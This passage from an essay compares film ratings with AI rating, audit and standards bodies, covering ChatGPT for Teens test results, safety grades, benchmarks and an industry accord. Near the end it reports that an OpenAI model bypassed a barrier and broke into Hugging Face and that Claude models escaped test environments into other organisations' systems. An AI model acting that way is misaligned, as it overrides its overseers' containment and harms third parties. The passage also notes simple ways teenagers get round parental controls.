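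Suppose, for example, that a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $60 less than its price to $40 more. Buyers would lose $10 on average, so nobody buys without some assurance. Each assessor can discover the true value and passes every product above its own cut-off. Buyers know each assessor's cut-off but can't test the product themselves, and the seller has to choose an assessor before anyone knows the result.

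| Assessor | Passes a product if its value minus its price is at least | Chance of a pass | Average gain to a buyer after a pass | Do people buy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | $0 | 40% | $20 | Yes |
| Moderate | −$20 | 60% | $10 | Yes |
| Lenient | −$38 | 78% | $1 | Yes |
| Very lenient | −$50 | 90% | −$5 | No |

The seller picks the lenient assessor because, of the passes that buyers still act on, its pass is the easiest to get. Nearly half of the products it passes are worth less than their price. If 100 sellers each submitted one product, buyers would gain about $800 in total with the strict assessor and $78 with the lenient one. Buyers in this example know that the assessor is lenient, but they still buy because buying is slightly better than not buying.

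A seller with a weaker product has to accept a stricter assessor. If the product's value ranged from $80 below the price to $20 above it, buyers who relied on a pass from the lenient assessor would lose $9 on average, so they would ignore it. Evidence from standard-setting bodies, which endorse new technologies, fits this. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that better standards tended to go to bodies friendlier to the sponsor, and that these bodies demanded fewer concessions.

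Outcomes are worse when buyers overestimate how strict an assessor is. Before 2008, investors trusted the top grades that credit-rating agencies gave to mortgage securities, even though the banks selling the securities had chosen and paid the agencies.

The film industry has avoided rater shopping because cinemas care about only one rater, CARA. Anyone could set up a rival, but the studios have promised to use CARA for their cinema releases, and a chain that turns away unrated films would not accept a PG-13 equivalent from an unknown company. Trademark law also stops rivals from using the familiar symbols. Websites such as Kids-in-Mind judge films too, but these sites have no reason to please producers because parents choose which of them to read.

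*Certifying New Technologies*, a related model, explains why a single rater benefits when its customers can't go elsewhere. A certifier that sides with users earns their trust but may drive away the sponsors whose products it needs. CARA can annoy a studio without losing its business, because the studio has no other rater for its cinema releases. But a filmmaker who thinks CARA is prudish has no alternative either, so one panel's idea of what parents want applies to nearly every film in American cinemas.

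This protection against ratings shopping weakens when a studio releases films on its own streaming service, because the studio can then choose for each film between CARA's rating and the service's own age label.

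## Who already rates AI systems, and what follows from a bad rating?

AI companies have little chance to choose a lenient rater, because most bodies that publish AI ratings don't wait for a company's consent. The Youth AI Safety Institute tests how chatbots treat children, the Future of Life Institute grades companies on how they manage risk, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, scores chatbots on their answers to thousands of hazardous prompts. None of them can stop a release, and there is little evidence so far that a bad result has changed what a company does.

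### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, launched the Institute in May 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said the Institute was modeled on crash-test ratings for cars, which show buyers how safe a car is and give carmakers a standard to meet.

Researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute pose as teenagers and use a product with its child protections switched on. They judge it against eight principles, such as safety and careful use of data, on a five-level scale from Minimal to Unacceptable risk. The Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* bases the overall rating on a grid that combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, rather than on an average. A harm in the most severe class makes a product Unacceptable even if the harm is only "infrequent", and benefits such as homework help do not offset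 it.

Five kinds of severe harm, such as helping a child to self-harm or reinforcing delusions, count as "Red Lines". For these, the Institute currently expects a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is the same underlying chatbot with a set of protections that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The company promised stronger safeguards around self-harm and eating disorders, more reminders to take a break, and no romantic language, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

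The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period. On 7 October the Institute rated the product an Unacceptable Risk for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

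The rating is based mainly on the crisis tests. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. Testers then scored the replies to a 13-year-old's account.

| Reply to the 201 crisis prompts | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
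| Points to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gives at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Uses urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The results varied a lot by topic. On depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

The fall from 77% to 74% is weak evidence that the teen settings made ChatGPT worse. It amounts to about six replies, which could be chance, and the Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The Institute also did not measure how well its scorers agreed with each other. But the rating doesn't depend on the comparison, because ChatGPT scored far below the 95% threshold in both rounds.

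The threshold also has a weakness, because a company could meet it by adding a hotline to every reply that mentions a feeling. ChatGPT already gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none of them needed one. The Institute warns that teenagers may stop reading such referrals.

Other failures are easier to confirm, since anyone with a suitable account can repeat the tests:

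- Parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor and not just answer. A teenager can leave this mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment.
- Parents can also set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down. A teenager can get round them by changing the device's time zone.
- Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.
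- Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing like young teenagers and sometimes giving their age as 13. OpenAI's age-prediction system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused sexual and romantic roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm. The clinicians who reviewed its crisis replies thought much of the content was sound.

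### OpenAI's objection

The most disputed finding concerns OpenAI's alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote as teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. None of these accounts triggered an alert. Two alerts arrived after the launch, both for an account that testers had used for weeks. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

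While reviewing a draft, OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time and some for longer. OpenAI then added the requirement to its help pages.

After publication, a spokesperson said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete" (TechCrunch, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"*, 2026).

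The objection weakens the Institute's explanation. The account that produced alerts had a long history, but it had also been linked for a long time, so either could be the reason. The two alerts arrived within an hour of testing on those topics, as OpenAI says they should. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover the new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours, which also produced no alerts. The Institute did not publish how many of these there were. It could settle much of this by leaving new accounts linked for a day and repeating the test.

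The delay cannot explain the missing hotlines or how easy it was to escape Study Hours. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also did not explain how its concerns affected the finding that ChatGPT still talked to teenagers like a friend. On the day of the rating, OpenAI released its own figures, which showed that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that, in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, they stopped or took a break within five minutes. Average use is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats the few teenagers who are in crisis.

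The rating got plenty of attention. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) both reported it the same day. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change in response by early December, apart from the new line on its help pages.

### Money from the companies it rates

The Institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, as well as philanthropists. It keeps editorial control over what it publishes, and its conflict-of-interest policy bars funders' current employees from its advisory board.

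Common Sense Media has other ties to OpenAI. The two agreed in January 2024 to work together on guidelines and educational materials, according to THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). Common Sense Media also announced that the two jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure that included independent safety audits.

These ties did not protect OpenAI from the lowest possible rating. However, Anthropic is a funder, and its Claude has the best rating of the big chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Claude as a Moderate risk and xAI's Grok as Unacceptable. Common Sense Media also rated Google's Gemini High and Meta AI Unacceptable. Claude may simply have done better in the tests, and a handful of ratings can't show bias in either direction.

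### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies rather than products. It received early support from Elon Musk, according to The American Bazaar. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) states that the grades are meant to create "reputational pressure" that offsets the commercial rewards for putting profit before safety.

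The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators range from whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities to how it protects whistleblowers. FLI's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked. FLI averaged their grades within each area, then averaged across areas.

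The table compares the result with the previous edition, from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
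| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Seven of the eight companies rated in both editions scored lower the second time, but some of the declines mean very little. OpenAI lost a letter grade because a 0.03 drop took its score across a grade boundary. The panel also gained a member, and FLI added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell much further, and those declines are harder to explain by such changes.

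The grades look better over a longer period. In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to *AI Safety Alert*, an article from the United Nations University. By July 2026, all of these companies except xAI had higher grades.

All the companies did worst on "existential safety", meaning their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade in that area was a D+.

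FLI cannot inspect the companies, so it has to assume their official reports are true. It admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices private. Some indicators also measure agreement with campaigners more than safety. One records whether a company answered FLI's survey. Another records whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely, though a careful company could reasonably decline to sign.

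FLI names its graders but keeps their individual grades confidential, whereas CARA hides both its ordinary raters' names and their votes. Unlike CARA, FLI also publishes the evidence its panel used, so a company or a journalist can check a grade against it.

### AILuminate

MLCommons began as a group that measured the speed of AI hardware and software. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, appeared in December 2024. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe how it tests chatbots for 12 hazards:

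- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation;
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm;
- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property;
- sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as health or elections.

Testers send the chatbot one prompt at a time, such as a request for help making a bomb, and record the answer. A group of AI models trained for the purpose then decides whether each answer violates the written standard. People check a small sample of these decisions.

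MLCommons publishes half of its roughly 24,000 prompts so that developers can practise, and keeps the other half for the official test, according to its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. A model trained on the published prompts would therefore still be tested on about 12,000 that it was not trained on.

The grade depends mostly on how the chatbot compares with a reference system. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference system combines the two safest models from a group of fairly small ones that anyone can download. The table uses MLCommons' published scale, and the table's last column assumes that the reference system gives a bad answer to 1% of 12,000 prompts, or 120.

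| Grade | Rule | Bad answers in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference | More than 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 181 to 360 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 60 to 180 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 12 to 59 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the best small open models, and a reader who takes it to mean "safe" will be misled. If the reference system gave bad answers 10% of the time, a chatbot could give 1,800 bad answers and still be rated Good. Grading against a reference system does have an advantage over film ratings, because a chatbot will have to improve to keep its grade if MLCommons updates the reference system as open models get safer. PG-13 films have become more violent without losing their rating.

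AILuminate leaves out long conversations, which is where the Institute found many of ChatGPT's problems. The standard test also doesn't measure how well a chatbot's safeguards hold up when users try hard to break them. Several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but all the models tested did worse against such attacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns buyers not to rely on the benchmark alone.

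MLCommons is the closest of the three raters to the film industry's arrangement. It is a nonprofit in the tax category that American trade associations use, and its board includes large and small companies as well as academics. People from Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Intel helped write the benchmark. Volunteers chose the hazards by consensus, so companies that sell chatbots had a say in what counts as a bad answer.

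### Compared with CARA

| | CARA | Youth AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Index | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it assesses | The whole film | A chatbot as teenagers use it | A company's safety practices | Single answers to set prompts |
| Company's consent | Needed, since the producer submits the film | Not needed | Not needed; the survey is optional | Not needed in principle for a public chatbot |
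| Access before release | Yes | No, but it has asked for it | Does not apply | Planned as a service |
| Control of a mark | Certification marks that parents know | No label on the product | No label on the product | Controls its name and logo; label planned |
| Who turns away a badly rated product | Many cinemas | Nobody is committed to | Nobody is committed to | Nobody is committed to |

A rater that does not need consent can assess companies that would never volunteer. FLI graded Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral even though they did not answer its latest survey. An independent film producer, by contrast, can decline a rating.

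The drawback is that an outside rating usually comes late. The Institute published its rating seven weeks after OpenAI announced the teen version. CARA's raters see a film before the public does, so a producer who faces an NC-17 can cut a scene without much embarrassment. The Institute shows companies its findings before publishing and notes any changes they make in time, but by then teenagers are already using the product. It has asked OpenAI for access before release, but OpenAI is free to refuse.

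MLCommons has gone furthest towards a rating system that companies would join by choice. In February 2026 it announced plans to let developers run practice and official tests before release, and to create a simple "Risk Label" (*AILuminate Global Assurance*, 2026). Its published terms already restrict how companies use the AILuminate name and logo. The trademark lets MLCommons stop a company from giving itself an AILuminate grade, much as trademark registration did for the NC-17 film rating, but parents and buyers would still have to learn what the label means. Some AI companies also want rating bodies of their own.

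### Do bad grades change what companies do?

Nobody appears to have properly measured the effect of a bad rating from any of the three raters. Most of the evidence is how companies behaved between one rating and the next, and it is not encouraging.

While FLI was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These companies had FLI's four highest grades. Public grading evidently did not stop them, though they might have weakened their promises further without it.

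Several companies did publish fuller safety frameworks in 2026, and Meta's was one reason its grade rose. But the Future of Life Institute itself notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A company that has to write a framework for regulators will get a better grade even if the Index had no influence on it.

The clearest effect of the Index may be on disclosure. Five companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called this a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not. Answering a survey also takes much less effort than changing how a company tests or releases its models.

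OpenAI's record with Common Sense Media is just as hard to interpret. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT a High Risk in October 2025, after OpenAI had added parental controls. A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) found ChatGPT and three rival chatbots unsafe for teenagers' mental-health support. OpenAI launched its teen version the following August, with new protections in some of the areas critics had raised. By then it also faced lawsuits over the deaths of users, so the ratings were at most one source of pressure among several. The Institute warns against comparing its 2025 and 2026 ratings, because both its tests and ChatGPT had changed.

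In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on how well their public disclosures matched the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average was just over half of the available points, and most companies scored zero for securing their models against theft. The scores are useful evidence of how well companies document that they keep voluntary promises, but a single round can't show whether being scored made them do better.

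A study of the effect would need to compare graded conduct with ungraded conduct. In July 2026, FLI first graded companies on how they handle military contracts and serious incidents. Researchers could record how companies handled both before that date, then see whether their conduct improved faster afterward than in areas FLI does not grade. They would have to choose areas that no new law or lawsuit affects, which may be the hardest part.

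## What industry-run rating and standards bodies are proposed for AI?

Several proposals would have AI companies voluntarily join a private scheme, as the film studios did. One would copy film ratings fairly directly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body modelled on the private regulator of American stockbrokers. In September 2026, six companies signed a short agreement at the White House to have their safety controls audited.

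### A rating system modelled on film

Kevin Frazier argued for film-style AI ratings in *A Voluntary AI Rating System Can Balance Innovation and Consumer Protection*, an article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The article apparently dates from late 2025. By then, families had sued over two teenagers who died by suicide after long use of AI companions, and state legislators were responding with new rules. Illinois had banned some kinds of AI therapy. California's legislature had passed a bill on children's AI companions, but the governor vetoed it.

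Frazier worries that states will write rules that contradict each other. Two states might both require a children's AI companion to be "factually accurate" and still disagree about how it should answer a question on faith or sexual identity, so a developer would need two versions. He argues that a large company could absorb the cost, but that the average startup has only $55,000 a month to run on.

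Under his alternative, developers could choose to submit their models to a third party, which would test them against published criteria. The categories might include "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate", "financial-advisory" and "expert-verified for legal or medical contexts". A developer could advertise the result and might also face less legal liability.

Frazier leaves open who would write the criteria. A panel of experts could do it, like the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, or an industry coalition, like the one that sets security rules for payment cards. Either way, he wants a governing council with members from large and small developers, state regulators, consumer groups, universities and civil society. Members would serve staggered terms so that nobody becomes entrenched.

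State attorneys general would enforce the system under existing laws against deceptive business practices. They could sue a company that invented or misstated a rating, and could check that the rating body applied its own standards. This would protect AI labels roughly as trademark law protects PG-13. Texas's attorney general had already investigated whether Pieces Technology, a Dallas company, had overstated its AI tool's accuracy, and the company settled. Frazier admits that attorneys general would need more money and engineers. They also could not make companies take part, because a company with no rating has nothing to misstate.

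Frazier's "child-safe" and "expert-verified" labels, which he calls ratings, are certifications because a model can fail to earn them. Every film gets some rating, but a chatbot that failed the "child-safe" test would presumably get no label, so a developer who expected to fail would have little reason to apply. The first developers to join would probably be those whose products would already pass, as in many other certification schemes.

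Frazier models the council on the Forest Stewardship Council, which divides votes equally among industry, environmental and community groups. He credits this structure with keeping the scheme credible for three decades. However, it did not stop forestry companies from setting up a weaker rival.

### Does the film history support the proposal?

Frazier writes that local theatres in the 1960s enforced vague prohibitions that made it hard to distribute a film nationwide. That description better fits the censor boards of the 1910s and 1920s. Few boards were still active by 1968, and the studios mostly feared future conflicting laws. This correction slightly strengthens Frazier's argument, because AI companies already face some of the conflicting laws that the studios were trying to prevent.

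His explanation of why film ratings succeeded is a bigger problem. He credits public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations, not government coercion. But the threat of legal controls helped Valenti win over film executives, and the cinemas' preference for rated films then kept producers in the system. Public accountability was fairly weak for nearly four decades.

Frazier doesn't name an AI equivalent of the cinemas that enforce film ratings. He expects parents to look for rated products and developers to earn more by supplying them. That might work for a homework tutor that a parent pays for, but it would have less effect on a free chatbot that a teenager opens in a browser.

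The film comparison has mostly come up in connection with children. Meta used PG-13 to describe what its chatbots should say to teenagers, while the Youth AI Safety Institute compares its ratings to crash tests. People designing a body for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have looked to finance instead.

### How the frontier plan lost its government supervisor

In April 2026 Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition gives each developer a reason to cut back on safety tests, even if all of them would prefer stricter rules. A developer that tests for longer releases its model later and may lose customers and investors to a rival.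 Anthropic gave much the same reason for abandoning a safety guarantee, saying that commitments made alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A voluntary body does not solve this problem, because rivals can stay out. Thomas wanted Congress to make membership compulsory and put a federal agency in charge of the body.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal oversight in June, and that Google's used the FINRA structure. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American-led standards body.

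Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later be required to release a model in the United States. The body would then be a licensing authority, which CARA has never been. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire top engineers and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

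Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Federal officials were already intervening without a settled system. Thomas recounts that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable the model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

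The federal plan then stalled. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang opposed it publicly, and a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This account comes from 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

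Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning an AI safety standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their discussions began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

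The film studios set up a private body to keep the government out, whereas these three AI companies turned to one after asking for a government supervisor and not getting it. They may be more willing than the studios were to accept strict rules, but nobody in the White House seems to be threatening a law if companies refuse to join.

### What the Standards Authority would do

The plan gives the Authority four main jobs, according to 李:

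- supporting tests of models by third parties before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

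Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect to cover Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, but the Authority could cover them later if their models met capability benchmarks that it would set itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

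Thomas had foreseen that established companies would have an interest in where the membership line falls, because it determines who pays the costs of the rules and who votes on them. He would initially set the line at models trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and leave any change to the government supervisor. Without a supervisor, the founding companies would effectively draw the line for their competitors.

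The people under discussion for the top posts came from both political parties and included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano's board seat would be awkward for an adviser to a body that sets standards for OpenAI.

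Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not specified what the Authority could do to a developer that broke its rules. The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

### FINRA's powers

FINRA is private, but federal law requires every brokerage firm, and every broker who works for one, to register with it before trading securities. Fees from its more than 3,000 member firms pay for most of its budget of about $1.3 billion.

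The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. A minor rule change takes effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors.

FINRA examines its members and investigates complaints. It can impose fines, suspend firms or order them to repay customers. It can also bar a broker for life. Because membership is compulsory, a barred broker has to leave the trade. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

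Even so, the industry has not always been honest. In a 1990s scandal, dealers avoided quoting share prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud from inside a member firm. Thomas thinks an AI body could watch perhaps a dozen companies more easily than FINRA watches thousands of brokers, but he acknowledges that each company would have far more political influence than a typical broker.

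### Closer to CARA than to FINRA

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned | CARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must take part | Every broker, by law | Undecided | MPA members, by agreement |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None | None |
| What it judges | How firms and brokers behave | Perhaps nothing directly, if auditors do the testing | Each film |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, a ban from the trade | Not set out | Loss of a rating, up to 90 days' exclusion |
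| Who makes exclusion hurt | The state | Nobody yet | Cinemas |
| Appeal to an outsider | SEC, then federal court | Not set out | Arbitration |

The Authority's planned work is closer to FINRA's, since it would write rules for how companies behave rather than sort products into categories. Its legal position would be the same as CARA's, because it would be a private body founded by some of the largest producers, with no statute behind it.

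The Authority would also lack the support that cinemas give CARA. If an AI developer released a model without a test that the Authority required, the Authority could criticise or expel the developer, but customers could keep using the model. FINRA could suspend a broker for a comparable offence, and CARA could revoke a film's rating, after which many cinemas would drop the film.

If the Authority leaves testing to accredited auditors, developers may shop for a lenient one. The Authority would have to check the auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who approved weak safety controls, even when the client was one of the Authority's founders.

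Competition law is another difficulty. Congress has given FINRA a legal basis for coordinating competitors, which Thomas argues protects it from antitrust claims. Three AI companies acting alone have no such protection. If the Authority refused to approve a rival's model and large customers then stopped buying it, the rival could bring a claim like the one in *Radiant Burners*, the case about the gas association's seal. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would give the companies an antitrust exemption.

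Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy worry more about money in their Council on Foreign Relations article, which they wrote before the companies dropped government oversight. They compare industry funding to the way banks paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. They would let AI companies pay only for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and not for defining what "safe" means. The Authority would not satisfy this condition, because the companies that must meet its standards are setting it up.

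The proposal for the Council describes a problem that neither CARA nor FINRA has had to face. A body with early access to every leading model would hold secrets that foreign intelligence services badly want, so some of its findings might have to be classified. It could not then fully explain its judgements publicly, even if its founders wanted it to.

### The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026

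Five days after the report about the Standards Authority, President Trump and six executives signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* gives its full title as "The White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". "SI" is short for super intelligence, the term Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use for AI. The executives who signed were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign.

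The text is about a page long. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep it from breaking into other systems.
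2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

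The accord on AI standards states no penalty for a company that ignores it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person safety committee, but did not explain who would sit on it or whether it could order a company to do anything.

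The outside audit is the accord's most useful promise, because someone other than the developer would look at the controls. But each company appoints its own auditor, and the accord does not set a standard for the audit. It also does not appear to require companies to publish the results, so the public might never hear about serious faults an auditor finds. CARA, which calls its system "the gold standard of voluntary industry self-regulation", at least gives the public a category and a reason for each film.

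A common auditing standard would help. The startup AIUC released one in 2025 with input from several AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The Standards Authority could also decide who is qualified to audit, although three of the accord's six signatories, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, did not help found the Authority. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the accord after opposing a federal regulator, which suggests they did not expect it to burden them much.

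Many of the practices in the accord already existed, and they had not always worked. Before the signing, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had bypassed a barrier meant to keep it off the web and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems without permission. An outside auditor might have found the weak barriers sooner, but under the accord it could only report them to the board committee and could not delay a model.

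David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, considered the accord a good step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

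Critics of self-regulation disagree about what should replace it. In September, Bill Gates said it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. But Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator under White House control and wants independent bodies to set the standards and do the auditing. In Britain, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the government's AI Security Institute, offers AI companies technical help with common standards but does not seek to impose requirements.

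The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, also a promise without explicit sanctions, is a discouraging precedent for the accord. But Responsible Care added outside verification only later, while the AI companies have promised outside audits from the start. Those audits should make broken promises easier to detect, provided the auditors are independent and someone outside the company sees their findings.

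## Where does the comparison between films and AI systems break down?

An auditor who checks an AI company's safety controls has a harder job than a film rater. CARA's raters watch one finished film from beginning to end and decide what most parents would think of it. An AI system can change the day after the audit, nobody can watch everything it might do, and it can harm people who have never used it.

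### A film stays the same after its rating

Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, CARA can check that every copy of a film matches the one its raters saw. CARA may keep a copy to compare with what the distributor is showing, and every copy must carry the number of the film's rating certificate. If a distributor sells a home version with deleted scenes, the packaging must warn buyers that it includes unrated material.

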